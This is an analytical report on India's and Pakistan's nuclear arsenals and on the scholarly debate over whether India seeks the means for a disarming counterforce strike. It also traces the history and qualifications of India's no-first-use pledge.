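# AI-enabled surveillance and the prospect of a disarming strike between India and Pakistan

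## The two arsenals, the distances between them and the main concepts

India and Pakistan have fought several wars since they became independent in 1947, and both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. India now has about 190 nuclear warheads and Pakistan about 170. A missile fired from one country can reach the other within minutes. In recent years some scholars have argued that India is acquiring the means, including satellites, drones and software that combines reports from many sensors, to find and destroy Pakistan's longer-range nuclear forces before Pakistan can use them. Others doubt that India intends this or that it would work. Much of the disagreement is about practical matters, such as how many launchers Pakistan has, how far their missiles fly and where the army keeps them in peacetime.

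### How analysts count the warheads

Neither government publishes the size of its arsenal. Khalid Kidwai, a retired general, spent 15 years as head of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. When he was asked for a rough number at a conference in Washington in March 2015, he replied "Take a guess", according to the transcript, the Carnegie Endowment's *A Conversation with Gen. Khalid Kidwai* (2015).

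The commonly used warhead estimates come from a handful of analysts. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives totals of 190 for India and 170 for Pakistan in January 2026. Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda also lead the nuclear information project at the Federation of American Scientists, a US think tank. In September 2026 the federation also put India's total at up to 190, according to Telangana Today's *India's nuclear arsenal estimated at 190 warheads* (2026). This does not independently confirm the SIPRI figure, because the same analysts produced both estimates.

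To estimate how many warheads each country could build, analysts start with fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a warhead needs. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates that India has produced about 730 kg of weapon-grade plutonium, give or take 170 kg. At roughly 4 kg per warhead, the low end (560 kg) would be enough for 140 warheads and the high end (900 kg) for 225. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* that Pakistan's stock of about 5,300 kg of highly enriched uranium and 580 kg of plutonium could theoretically be enough for 308 to 569 warheads.

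The analysts do not believe that Pakistan has built nearly that many warheads. States hold some material in reserve, and a warhead is of little use without a missile or aircraft to carry it. So they next count launchers, using satellite photographs of garrisons, as well as parades and test announcements. They allow about one warhead for each launcher and add a few for missiles close to entering service. For Pakistan, this gives 162 warheads for launchers and aircraft plus 8 extra, or 170 in total.

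The Pakistani total is therefore mostly a count of vehicles and aircraft, and any mistake in that count carries over into the warhead estimate. A launcher with a second missile in reserve might have two warheads, while one with a purely conventional role has none. Kristensen and colleagues have less confidence in their Pakistani figures than in those for most other nuclear states. Long-range forecasts have been less accurate still. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency expected Pakistan to have 60 to 80 warheads by 2020.

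India's estimated warhead count is rising faster than Pakistan's. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) put India's count at 172 in September 2024, and SIPRI's estimate rose from 180 in 2025 to 190 in 2026, according to The Week's *India expands nuclear arsenal to 190 warheads, deploys some for first time* (2026). Pakistan's estimated count has stayed at 170 since 2023, although Kristensen and colleagues think it could reach about 200 by the late 2020s.

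### The forces by type and range

The table sorts Kristensen and Korda's figures for January 2026 by range. The figures are for launchers or aircraft, with one warhead for each, unless the table gives warheads instead.

| Type | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 48 Jaguar and Mirage 2000H (1,600–1,850 km) | 36 Mirage III and V (2,100 km) |
| Land missiles under 500 km | 24 Prithvi-II (250–350 km) | 24 Nasr (70 km); 10 Abdali (200 km); 16 Ghaznavi (300 km); 12 Babur cruise missile launchers (350–450 km) |
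| Land missiles, 500–1,000 km | 16 Agni-I (over 700 km) | 16 Shaheen-I and IA (750–900 km) |
| Land missiles, 1,000–3,000 km | 16 Agni-II (over 2,000 km) | 24 Ghauri (1,250 km); 24 Shaheen-II (2,000 km) |
| Land missiles over 3,000 km | 16 Agni-III, 8 Agni-IV and 8 Agni-V, with 48 warheads in all | None |
| Submarine missiles | K-15 (700 km), 12 warheads | None in service |
| Stored for further missiles | About 26 warheads | About 8 warheads |
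| Total | About 190 warheads | About 170 warheads |

The Agni-V's row has extra warheads because the missile can carry up to three, each aimed at its own target, an arrangement called MIRV. India's dozen submarine warheads may already go to sea on occasional patrols. A third Indian missile submarine, INS Aridhaman, entered service on 3 April 2026, according to Indian press reports cited in the Arms Control Association's *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (2026), though the government has not formally announced it. Pakistan is developing the 2,750 km Shaheen-III, a multiple-warhead missile named Ababeel and a cruise missile for submarines, but the count does not yet include any launchers for them.

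Sources disagree on some of the ranges. After a test in May 2025, Pakistan said the Abdali could fly 450 km, but it had earlier claimed 180 km, and SIPRI lists 200 km. Pakistan gives the Shaheen-II a range of 1,500 km, lower than the US intelligence figure of 2,000 km.

Of Pakistan's 126 land-based launchers, 62 carry missiles with ranges under 500 km, and only the 48 Ghauri and Shaheen-II launchers carry missiles that reach beyond 1,000 km. An attacker who wanted to protect India's interior would therefore have far fewer than 170 targets to find. The shorter-range missiles would still be a serious threat to Indians near the border. A Ghaznavi cannot reach Delhi from Pakistani soil, but it could reach Amritsar, a city of more than a million people close to the border.

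Both countries' nuclear aircraft and several of their missile types are dual-capable, meaning they can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Kristensen and colleagues think every Pakistani launcher is dual-capable. An Indian analyst with a clear photograph of a Shaheen launcher could not tell from the vehicle alone whether its role was conventional or nuclear, and an Indian attack on Pakistan's conventional missiles could destroy part of its nuclear force by accident. Pakistani officers who detected an Indian missile in flight would also struggle to tell which kind of warhead it carried.

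### Counterforce, countervalue, disarming strikes and pre-emption

Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons, launchers and command system. An Indian strike on the missile garages at Pano Aqil, a garrison in southern Pakistan, would be counterforce even if India used only conventional explosives.

Countervalue means attacking cities and economic targets. A Pakistani nuclear missile strike on Mumbai would be an example. Cities do not move, so attacking them does not require much intelligence or accuracy. In a counterforce attack on mobile missiles, the attacker needs a good idea of where each launcher is at the time, which is why surveillance has become so important to the argument about India's intentions.

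A disarming strike is a counterforce attack meant to leave the opponent unable to retaliate with long-range nuclear weapons. India would have to destroy or paralyse nearly all of the 48 Ghauri and Shaheen-II launchers, along with Pakistan's nuclear-capable aircraft, before Pakistan could use them. The strike would have to be this thorough because two or three surviving missiles could each destroy much of a city.

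Pre-emption means striking first in the belief that an enemy attack is imminent. If Pakistani commanders fired first because they thought an Indian attack was a few hours away, that would be pre-emption, whether they aimed at Indian air bases or cities.

### India's other opponent

India lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested its first nuclear weapon two years later. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China now has about 620 warheads, more than three times India's total. An Agni-II can already reach all of Pakistan from Indian territory, so the longer-range Agni-III, IV and V would make little sense if Pakistan were India's only adversary. Kristensen and Korda judge that over the past decade India has put more of its resources into longer-range weapons that appear to be focused on China, although the rivalry with Pakistan still heavily influences its planning.

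This makes Indian purchases hard to interpret. Growth in the Indian arsenal is weak evidence of a plan against Pakistan when so much of that growth is in missiles with ranges of more than 3,000 km. But a satellite or a more accurate guidance system that India acquires with China in mind may work just as well over Pakistan, and Pakistani planners have to plan for what India can do. Kidwai complained in 2015 that an Indian missile supposedly meant for China can cover a great deal else once India points it in another direction.

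### Distance and depth

India lies along Pakistan's whole eastern side, from Kashmir to the Arabian Sea. Pakistan is narrow for its length, so its armed forces have little room to place anything far from India. Kristensen and colleagues describe six garrisons that may house nuclear-capable missiles, and suspect there are eight or nine in total. Gujranwala, in the north-east, is about 60 km from the border, Pano Aqil is 85 km from it, and Akro, near Hyderabad, is about 145 km from it.

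The most remote of the six is Khuzdar, in the western province of Balochistan, where satellite photographs have shown what are probably Ghauri or Shaheen-II launchers. The published coordinates put it about 250 km west of Pano Aqil, which is 85 km from the border, so Khuzdar is at most about 335 km from India. An Agni-I, with a range of over 700 km, could therefore reach any of the six garrisons from well inside Indian territory. However, these are peacetime locations, and knowing them helps an attacker much less once the launchers have driven away.

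India has much more space than Pakistan in which to base its weapons. Kidwai said in 2015 that Pakistan chose a range of 2,750 km for the Shaheen-III so that the missile could reach the Andaman and Nicobar Islands, far out in the Bay of Bengal, where he thought India might base strategic weapons. Kristensen and colleagues point out that the missile could reach the islands only from the far east of Pakistan. Its crew would therefore have to drive towards the Indian border to hit bases there.

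### Cold Start, Nasr and full-spectrum deterrence

Pakistan's short-range nuclear weapons have a separate history, which begins with attacks by militants. In December 2001 gunmen attacked India's parliament. India blamed groups based in Pakistan and sent its army to the border, but the mobilisation took weeks and ended without a war. Indian officers then looked for a faster option. Their idea, called Cold Start, was a limited conventional attack that would punish Pakistan without provoking a nuclear response.

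Kidwai describes Cold Start as a simultaneous attack by eight or nine Indian formations, each about the size of an armoured brigade, within 48 to 96 hours of an order. Kristensen and colleagues put the force at roughly 32,000 to 36,000 troops. They call Cold Start an "alleged" plan, while Kidwai speaks of it as an established doctrine. This disagreement matters less to the history of Pakistan's weapons than the fact that Pakistan's planners believed the plan was real.

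Kidwai told the 2015 conference that these planners had tried to work out why India thought such an attack was safe. They concluded that India had noticed a gap. Pakistan's longer-range missiles could destroy Indian cities, but India doubted that any Pakistani leader would use them over a shallow incursion by a few brigades. Some people in India, he said, even talked of calling Pakistan's nuclear bluff. Pakistan wanted to "plug this particular gap," as he put it, with a weapon small enough for the threat to be believable.

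The result was the Nasr, a solid-fuel ballistic missile carried on a truck with four launch tubes. US intelligence has listed it as deployed since 2013. Its range, originally 60 km and now 70 km, is too short to reach strategic targets inside India. Kristensen and colleagues conclude that Pakistan intends it only for use against invading troops, some of whom would by then be on Pakistani soil.

Peter Lavoy, a former US defence official, asked Kidwai in an interview whether such weapons make nuclear war more likely. He said the United States had given up its own short-range systems partly because it worried about mixing nuclear weapons with conventional forces on a battlefield. Kidwai replied that the Nasr makes war less likely, because India must "think twice, if not ten times" before it attacks. He dismissed India's threat of massive retaliation against any nuclear use as unrealistic, since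 Pakistan would have enough weapons left to reply in kind.

Kidwai was confident that the Nasr had worked, but his evidence is weak. As proof that limited war under the nuclear shadow does not work, he cited the crises of 2001–2002 and 2008. Both came before the Nasr entered service, so the missile could not have held India back. Kidwai also built the force he was defending. His account is good evidence of what Pakistan wanted the Nasr to do, but much weaker evidence that India gave up a planned invasion because of it.

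The Nasr was part of a wider change of policy. Pakistan had begun with what it called credible minimum deterrence, and Kidwai said it had already reached the number of weapons this required. It then raised the number for full-spectrum deterrence, a policy of holding nuclear options at the tactical, operational and strategic levels. Kidwai (2023) set out the policy in more detail in *25 years of Yom Takbeer*, a message for the anniversary of Pakistan's tests. By then he was an adviser to the National Command Authority, the body chaired by the prime minister that decides on nuclear weapons. According to the message, as quoted by Kristensen and colleagues, Pakistan's weapons cover distances "from zero meters to 2750 kilometers", and its possible targets include cities, battlefield forces and India's nuclear weapons, which have "no place" to hide. Pakistan therefore claims a counterforce option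 too.

India has not launched the ground offensive that Kidwai described. It has answered later militant attacks mainly with aircraft and missiles, and two of those crises have shaped the debate since:

- February 2019: after a suicide bombing by a Pakistan-based militant group, Indian aircraft dropped bombs near the Pakistani town of Balakot, and Pakistan shot down an Indian jet and captured its pilot.
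- May 2025: after a terrorist attack at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, India launched conventional strikes on Pakistani air and missile bases, including some that analysts believe have nuclear missions.

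## Is India building the means for a disarming strike?

The best-known case that India is looking for a way to disarm Pakistan is *India's Counterforce Temptations*, a 2019 article in *International Security* by the political scientists Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang. They argue that India is deliberately developing options to destroy Pakistan's longer-range nuclear weapons, but that an attempt would probably fail. Showing that such a strike would not work therefore does not refute their claim that India is developing these options.

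### The reasoning behind a disarming strike

The argument starts with militant attacks on India. Militants killed more than 30,000 Indian civilians and security personnel in the three decades before the article appeared, and the Indian government blames most of these deaths on Pakistani support for the militants. India's nuclear weapons and stronger conventional forces did not stop the attacks. In November 2008 gunmen killed 166 people in Mumbai. The Indian army had devised its Cold Start plan for this kind of provocation, but Prime Minister Manmohan Singh did not use it. Clary and Narang reason that any Indian attack large enough to hurt the Pakistani army would also have risked a nuclear reply.

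Pakistan's short-range Nasr missile made India's problem worse. In its official doctrine, India threatens massive retaliation for any nuclear attack on its territory or its forces, which most outside observers have taken to mean the destruction of Pakistani cities. If Pakistan fired one or two Nasr missiles at an Indian tank column on Pakistani soil, carrying out that threat would mean killing millions of civilians in return for the loss of some soldiers, and many analysts doubt that any Indian prime minister would do it. A smaller reply, such as one nuclear weapon on a military base, is easier to believe, but Pakistan would still have its long-range missiles and could use them to destroy an Indian city.

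A disarming strike seems to offer India a way to use its larger conventional forces without fear of losing Delhi or Mumbai, which might finally deter militant attacks. Pakistan has only a few dozen weapons that can threaten most of India's large cities. By destroying them, India could also keep its promise of massive retaliation without aiming at cities, because its doctrine does not specify targets.

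This reasoning also creates pressure to strike first. If Pakistan expected a disarming strike after using a single Nasr, it would have a reason to fire its long-range missiles at the start, and India would then have a reason to attack before Pakistan fired anything. A country that planned only to retaliate against cities could wait. Clary and Narang think the pressure to strike first may explain why several senior Indians have questioned how strictly the no-first-use pledge binds India.

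India's strikes of 2019 and 2025 weakened part of the argument. They showed that Indian leaders had more room for conventional retaliation than they used in 2008, even with Pakistan's nuclear weapons in place. But the 2019 strikes did not prevent the Pahalgam attack six years later, and an Indian leader might still want more freedom to retaliate.

### Why an attempt would probably fail

Clary and Narang consider a case in which India destroys 90 per cent of Pakistan's strategic weapons. They estimate that about five missiles would survive, which would normally be enough to deter any reasonable Indian leader. A tenth of the 48 Ghauri and Shaheen-II launchers in the latest counts is also about five. India would need missile defences that could stop the surviving missiles, and in 2019 it had nothing close to that.

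Pakistan's nuclear-capable aircraft are a separate problem, because their crews can fly them to other airfields in a crisis. Clary and Narang work out how many warheads India would need to attack all the places where the aircraft might be:

| Targets | Warheads for each | Warheads | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 main operating bases | 2 | 22 | 22 |
| 24 other airfields with paved runways over 7,500 feet | 1 | 24 | 46 |
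| 43 airfields with shorter runways that the Mirage 5 might be able to use | 1 | 43 | 89 |

The 89 warheads include none for missile launchers, underground stores or the stretches of motorway from which Pakistani pilots practise flying. India has about 68 warheads for the Prithvi-II, Agni-I, Agni-II and K-15, the missiles whose ranges suit targets in Pakistan. It could add its aircraft and longer-range missiles, but would then have very little left to deter China.

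India's warheads may also be too small for some of these targets. Kristensen and Korda report that the 1998 tests demonstrated yields of up to 12 kilotons, and they think later designs might reach 40. Clary and Narang cite an American study from 1954 that considered a 40-kiloton explosion at a bomber base. It found that moving the bombers to the edge of the base would reduce losses from 80 per cent to 22 per cent.

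Lalwani and Haegeland (2017), in *The Debate Over Indian Nuclear Strategy is Heating Up*, suggested a much shorter target list. They thought Indian leaders might persuade themselves that they needed nuclear missiles for only 15 to 30 strategic targets and could leave the rest, including the Nasr batteries, to conventional missiles and aircraft. Such a short list is plausible if Pakistan's launchers are still in their eight or nine suspected garrisons and its aircraft are at their usual bases. But India would be most likely to consider a strike during a serious crisis, when Pakistan would probably have moved many of them.

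### Accuracy, multiple warheads and range

India could be developing the means for a disarming strike even if such a strike would not yet work, so the claim about its intentions has to rest on other evidence. Clary and Narang rely heavily on the weapons India has bought and built. In 2003 India had perhaps 30 to 40 warheads, which it could deliver by aircraft or short-range Prithvi missiles. By 2018 it had 130 to 140 warheads and several types of Agni missile. Clary and Narang argue that many of the newer weapons do more than retaliation requires.

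Accuracy matters more for a disarming strike than for an attack on cities. A warhead that lands 500 metres off target will still destroy the middle of a city, but it may leave a buried bunker intact. A larger warhead is an inefficient way to compensate, because the radius of blast damage grows only with the cube root of the yield. Destroying the same kind of target at twice the distance takes a bomb eight times as powerful, and halving the miss distance has much the same effect. India's state missile developer, the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), has advertised its missiles' precision for years and has invested in warhead guidance that uses radar or optical sensors to match the terrain below.

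A reviewer for South Asian Voices, an online magazine about the region's security, objects that greater missile accuracy is a global trend. China's missiles are becoming more accurate too, and the reviewer knows of no country that has turned down better guidance. By Clary and Narang's standard, India would have to hold back its technology to prove that it had no counterforce plans. The objection is strong because engineers would probably have pursued better guidance under any strategy, even though it widens the choice of targets.

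Clary and Narang also singled out the BrahMos, a fast and precise cruise missile that India developed with Russia. A planned version with a range of 800 km seemed to them uniquely suited to counterforce. They suggested that the BrahMos, Prahaar, Nirbhay and Shourya missiles might eventually carry nuclear warheads. Seven years later, Kristensen and Korda listed none of the four among India's nuclear forces, which makes it less likely that India was building a broad set of short-range nuclear options.

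A conventional BrahMos could still be useful against a hangar or the entrance to a bunker. In March 2022, India accidentally launched what appeared to be a conventional BrahMos, which landed 124 km inside Pakistan. India's strikes in May 2025 showed that it was willing to attack bases with suspected nuclear missions.

Clary and Narang expected a disarming strike to require nuclear weapons, partly because so many conventional ones would be needed and partly because a nuclear blast can destroy a launcher whose position is only roughly known. They note that one retired commander of India's nuclear forces believes conventional weapons would be enough. The 2025 strikes support the commander's view for fixed bases, but they are not evidence that India could destroy launchers hidden in the countryside.

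India's work on multiple warheads could also be meant for either retaliation or a disarming strike. Kristensen and Korda report that in March 2024 India tested an Agni-V missile with several re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere. If China destroyed most of India's missiles in a surprise attack, each surviving Agni-V could do more damage in return. Adding warheads is also a cheaper way to insure against such losses than building more missiles. According to Clary and Narang, an American intercontinental missile of the 1970s cost at least six times as much as one of its warheads. They add that an attacker can use the same technology to hit several bases with one missile.

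An Agni-V can fly more than 5,000 km, so its crew would have to fire it on an unusually high or low path to hit Pakistan. This is possible, but India's eight launchers carry a total of only 24 warheads. If India used all of these against Pakistan, it would have no multiple-warhead missiles left for China.

The order in which India introduced its missiles is better evidence of its priorities. By Kristensen and Korda's dates, the Agni-II entered service in 2011. The only land-based nuclear missiles India has added since are the long-range Agni-III (2018), Agni-IV (2022) and Agni-V (2023). If India's main aim had been to disarm Pakistan, additional medium-range missiles would have been more useful.

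China is a weaker explanation for the next missile, the Agni-P, than for the Agni-V. The Agni-P has a range of 1,000 to 2,000 km, so it could reach targets across Pakistan and in parts of south-western China, but not Beijing, which is more than 2,000 km from the nearest Indian territory. Kristensen and Korda expect India to deploy it in about 2027. India may simply want to replace the Agni-I and Agni-II as they age.

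### Canisters, submarines and the 12 deployed warheads

A disarming strike would have to be fast, and India's nuclear forces used to take time to prepare because civilian agencies held some of the warhead components while the military held the missiles. Staff would have had to bring them together in a crisis, and Pakistan might have seen this happening. Clary and Narang say it is "largely a myth" that India still keeps its whole force this way.

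Part of their evidence is the canisterised missile, which crews store and transport in a sealed tube. The tube protects the solid fuel but makes it harder to keep the warhead separate, so the warhead is probably already on the missile. Former officers and civilian officials they interviewed also suggested that India could ready some of its weapons for use against Pakistan within seconds or minutes. Some said that India stored bombs in bunkers at the same bases as the aircraft that would carry them.

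Most of these interviewees are anonymous, so other researchers cannot easily check what they said. Later estimates broadly support a change in readiness but are more cautious about its size. In 2024 the Federation of American Scientists said India appeared to be fitting some warheads to missiles in advance. Kristensen and Korda write only that India "could be shifting" in this direction.

In their 2026 SIPRI chapter, Kristensen and Korda estimate that India has 12 deployed warheads, all on one submarine that makes occasional patrols. The number matches a full load for INS Arihant, which has four launch tubes and can carry up to 12 K-15 missiles. Kristensen and Korda infer the estimate from India's patrols and its use of canisters, and they stress that it is very uncertain. It includes no warheads on land-based missiles or at air bases, so it describes a much less ready force than Clary and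 Narang's interviewees did.

The submarine patrols are weak evidence of a plan to strike first. Countries put nuclear missiles on submarines mainly because an enemy that destroys their airfields and garrisons may still be unable to find a submarine at sea. The warheads have to be on board already, since fitting them during a patrol would probably be too complicated. India would need the same patrols even if it intended only to retaliate. And 12 fairly small warheads would add little to an attack that needed dozens more.

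Pakistan has some reasons to worry about India's submarines. The short-range K-15 missile can reach Pakistan from Indian waters, but it can't reach any major Chinese city. Clary and Narang point out that a missile on a low, flat path would give less warning, and that India has tested the longer-range K-4 in ways that seem more relevant to Pakistan than to China.

The K-15, however, looks like a temporary weapon. Kristensen and Korda expect India to retire it once the K-4, which has a range of 3,500 km, is fully operational. INS Arighaat, India's second missile submarine, has launched the K-4 twice, most recently in December 2025. When a fourth submarine enters service, probably in 2027, the three newest boats together will have room for 20 K-4s. Those missiles would let India retaliate against Chinese cities from the Indian Ocean, which it has so far been unable to do.

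High readiness on land is harder to explain, because a country that promises to wait for a nuclear attack before using its own weapons does not need to fire within minutes. But a missile sealed in a canister is also easier to move out of danger quickly, so canisters would help India survive a Chinese or Pakistani first strike as well as launch one of its own.

### What the critics dispute

Some Indian strategists have long been sceptical of disarming strikes. General K. Sundarji, who led the Indian army in the 1980s, dismissed them as "think-tank myths" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2017). Sundarji died in 1999, before India had most of the weapons now in dispute.

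Manpreet Sethi, of the Centre for Air Power Studies in New Delhi, is a persistent critic of the counterforce argument. In *Perceptions of India's Nuclear Capability Buildup*, one of The Diplomat's *Counterforce* articles, she argued that India's basic philosophy of nuclear deterrence had not changed. A writer for South Asian Voices credits her with the argument that India lacks the accuracy and surveillance for a credible first strike.

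Sethi (2023) went further in a review for the Arms Control Association, arguing that China, India and Pakistan all lack the ability to launch a first strike certain to disarm an opponent. For comparison, she noted that the United States has not risked attacking North Korea's nuclear weapons, although its arsenal is close to 100 times larger and its surveillance is far better. She added that the three countries are so close together that none could escape the effects of even a modest nuclear exchange.

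These are good reasons to think India would not order a strike. But Clary and Narang also think a strike would probably fail, so Sethi disagrees with them less on this point than she might seem to. Her example of American caution over North Korea shows only that a country can build counterforce weapons and still decide not to use them, since the United States has invested in such weapons for decades.

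Ashley Tellis, a former adviser at the US embassy in New Delhi, challenges the claim about India's intentions more directly. *Striking Asymmetries* (Tellis, 2022) compares the Chinese, Indian and Pakistani nuclear programmes since 1998. According to Sethi's review, Tellis found "strategic conservatism" in India, with a modest arsenal, a fairly relaxed posture and an emphasis on weapons that can survive an attack. In this view, India does not need many warheads or highly accurate missiles because of its no-first-use pledge. However, Tellis included counterforce weapons and better surveillance among the developments that could make the region less stable.

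Tellis wrote before the multiple-warhead test of 2024 and before SIPRI estimated that India had deployed warheads at sea, so his description "relaxed" is now less convincing, at least for the submarines. India could also be cautious overall, as he argues, but make an exception for Pakistan. Clary and Narang believe India still plans to retaliate against Chinese cities and is changing its approach only towards Pakistan.

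In *Article Review 127* for H-Diplo, an online forum for historians and political scientists, Shankar (2019) accepted that India is moving towards counterforce, or at least appears to be. He was less convinced that a change in official thinking explains this, because the evidence for such a change came mainly from three senior figures, and people who want to change a policy tend to speak up more than people who are happy with it. Lalwani and Haegeland had already defended the use of such statements, arguing that officials of this rank knew others would study their words, and that two of the three had made their comments in publications, with time to revise them. This makes it likely that the officials meant what they said, but it does not show that the government agreed. Clary and Narang themselves say that there may be no official consensus in Delhi.

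### China, technological momentum, prestige and drift

India's rivalry with China explains much of its recent nuclear build-up, especially the Agni-III, IV and V and K-4 missiles. It is a weaker explanation for the Agni-P missile, or for why India would keep weapons meant for Pakistan at high readiness.

Technological momentum is another possible explanation. The reviewer for South Asian Voices argues that India's scientists have a record of developing weapons that the armed forces did not request. In the 1960s DRDO and its missile laboratory won political approval for an anti-aircraft missile based on a Soviet design, without formal advice from the military. In 1971 India's leaders planned an intercontinental missile with a range of 8,000 km, again without consulting the armed forces. Clary and Narang reply that India is still a poor country with closely examined defence budgets, so politicians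 would not keep paying for expensive, precise weapons without a purpose. Shankar is unconvinced, because governments do waste money on technology and scientists can persuade them that it is necessary. He adds that Narang himself argued convincingly in 2013 that DRDO was doing this.

Momentum explains prototypes better than it explains deployed forces. Scientists may be able to get money for a test launch, but a missile unit also needs trained crews and a garrison, and the armed forces have to want it. The explanation fits the Prahaar, Nirbhay and Shourya quite well, since none of them has appeared in SIPRI's list of nuclear forces, but it fits the Agni-V, which India has deployed, less easily.

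India's scientists and politicians may also want advanced weapons for prestige. The South Asian Voices reviewer gives the example of the nuclear submarine, which India began to consider in the late 1960s although conventional submarines and anti-ship missiles were cheaper and easier to obtain. Prestige could help explain a widely publicised missile test. But if Clary and Narang's interviewees are right that India stored bombs near its aircraft, prestige would not explain it, because the storage was meant to be secret.

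Shankar also raises the possibility of policy drift, in which particular officials and agencies push India towards counterforce without an overall government decision. This fits the lack of an official consensus. Clary and Narang consider uncontrolled drift unlikely but warn that it could be more worrying than a deliberate plan, because India might take on the risks of counterforce without meaning to. They also doubt that India is bluffing to make Pakistan spend money on countermeasures, because those countermeasures could make a nuclear war more likely and so harm India too.

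More than one of these explanations may be correct. Scientists might start developing a missile for prestige, the government might fund it because of China, and military planners might later find a use for it against Pakistan. Lalwani and Haegeland similarly think that scientists and engineers have led the build-up, and that their work would let India change its strategy quickly if political leaders decided to. The evidence up to 2026 supports this limited conclusion better than the claim that India has a settled plan to disarm Pakistan.

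### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Several developments over the next few years could make India's intentions clearer:

- The number of Agni-P launchers. India has 32 launchers for the Agni-I and Agni-II. If the Agni-P replaces them and the total stays about the same, routine modernisation is a good explanation. A total of 60 or more would suggest that India wanted to attack many more targets at medium range.
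- The way India tests the Agni-V. Repeated tests of several warheads over the distances to Pakistani bases would be hard to explain by China alone.
- The number of warheads. The South Asian Voices reviewer points out that a counterforce strategy needs far more warheads than retaliation does, because the attacker must allow for decoys and keep a reserve. The latest yearly rise, of about 10 warheads, is modest. Kristensen and Korda think that the warheads India has in storage may be for additional Agni-Vs as well as the Agni-P and K-4. A much faster increase, mostly for medium-range missiles, would support Clary and Narang.
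- Training and communications. To hit mobile launchers, India would need to send a new location to a missile crew within minutes and practise changing targets at short notice. Such work brings little prestige and is of little use for retaliation against cities, so regular exercises of this kind would be strong evidence of a counterforce plan.
- The origin of the requirements. Internal records might show whether military planners asked for greater accuracy because they had Pakistani launchers in mind, or whether DRDO developed it first and looked for a use afterwards. India is unlikely to release such records soon.

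## India's no-first-use pledge and the statements that qualify it

India has pledged since 1998 not to use nuclear weapons first. A nuclear disarming strike before Pakistan had fired any nuclear weapon would break that pledge, unless India treated an imminent Pakistani launch as the start of an attack. Since 2000, several senior Indians have suggested that India might do so. A conventional strike on Pakistani launchers would not break the pledge, which covers only nuclear weapons.

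### The 1999 draft and the 2003 summary

India offered Pakistan a mutual no-first-use agreement in 1994, as Sundaram and Ramana (2018) recount in *India and the policy of no first use of nuclear weapons*. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee told parliament in December 1998 that India had adopted the policy on its own.

In August 1999 the Indian government released a draft doctrine by the National Security Advisory Board, a group of outside experts. Its central promise, as reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *India's Draft Nuclear Doctrine*, is that India "will not be the first to initiate a nuclear strike". Clary and Narang think the word "initiate" left room for India to fire first if it detected Pakistani preparations for a nuclear attack. This reading is strained, because the country that fires the first missile has normally initiated the strike. The board also described the policy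 as "retaliation only" and wanted forces that could survive a first strike.

Jaswant Singh, then foreign minister, said in November 1999 that India's draft nuclear doctrine was not government policy. In the same interview, published in Arms Control Today as *Clarifying India's Nascent Nuclear Doctrine* (1999), he said that India had rejected launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors report an incoming attack, and that retaliation did not have to be instantaneous. This position is hard to reconcile with a plan to fire even earlier, before Pakistan had launched its missiles.

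India published only a summary of its official doctrine, on 4 January 2003. Clary and Narang attribute its release to a December boast by Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, that he had warned India not to expect a conventional war if it attacked.

In the summary, the Prime Minister's Office (2003) dropped the draft's word "initiate" and limited the use of nuclear weapons to "retaliation against a nuclear attack" on India or on its troops anywhere. This is stricter than the draft, because India cannot retaliate against an attack that Pakistan has prepared but not begun.

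The summary also introduced an exception that keeps open the option of nuclear retaliation for a "major attack" with biological or chemical weapons. This would be a first use of nuclear weapons, but the exception does not justify pre-emption because the attack would already have happened. CSIS's *India's Nuclear Doctrine* lists objections to the exception, including the difficulty of deciding which attacks are "major" and the chance that the attackers are not acting for a state.

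The table applies the plain meaning of each text to five situations.

| Situation | 1999 draft | 2003 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistani crews fit warheads and leave their garrisons | India must wait, unless preparations count as initiating a strike | India must wait |
| India believes a nuclear launch is minutes away | India must wait, with the same possible exception | India must wait |
| A Pakistani nuclear missile is in flight | India may fire | Unclear: the attack may begin at launch or only at the explosion |
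| A nuclear weapon explodes among Indian troops in Pakistan | India may fire | India may fire |
| Pakistan makes a major chemical attack on India | India may not use nuclear weapons | India may use nuclear weapons |

### What Indian officials have said since 2000

Prime Minister Vajpayee made the first qualifying remark in February 2000. Responding to Pakistani nuclear threats, he said Pakistan was mistaken if it thought India would "wait for them to drop a bomb and face destruction". He did not say what India would do instead, and his words could describe a conventional attack on the launchers as well as a nuclear one. Sundaram and Ramana think he was making a nuclear threat, because leaders usually veil such threats. Their reading is plausible, but a deliberately vague threat is poor evidence that India actually planned to use nuclear weapons first.

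In December 2002 a later advisory board suggested that Vajpayee's government withdraw the pledge, arguing that other nuclear states had not made the same promise, although China had done so in 1964. The government published the pledge anyway about two weeks later. Dawn's *New Delhi to stay with N-doctrine* reports that George Fernandes, the serving defence minister, said India stood by it because India could strike back after a nuclear attack. The Rajya Sabha's *Review of nuclear defence policy* (2003) records a junior foreign minister's reply restating the policy in parliament.

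In October 2010 Shivshankar Menon, then national security adviser and chair of the council that carries out India's nuclear decisions, told the National Defence College that India's policy was "no first use against non-nuclear weapon states". The word "non-nuclear" caused controversy because it could imply that the pledge did not cover Pakistan or China.

Vipin Narang thought at the time that the wording of the speech was a slip. In IDSA's *Did India Change its Nuclear Doctrine?* (2011), he pointed out that without the word "first" the phrase would be India's usual promise never to use nuclear weapons against states without them. Foreign Secretary Nirupama Rao also repeated the unqualified no-first-use pledge in January 2011. By 2019 Narang and Clary gave the speech more weight, partly because the foreign ministry had left it uncorrected on its website. This is weak evidence of a new policy,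 since ministries leave many mistakes on their websites.

Jaswant Singh defended the pledge in 1999, but in 2011, by then a former minister, he told parliament that it was greatly in need of revision. He did not explain how threatening first use would make India safer, and he declined to elaborate when Shashank Joshi asked him (Joshi 2015, *India's Nuclear Anxieties*).

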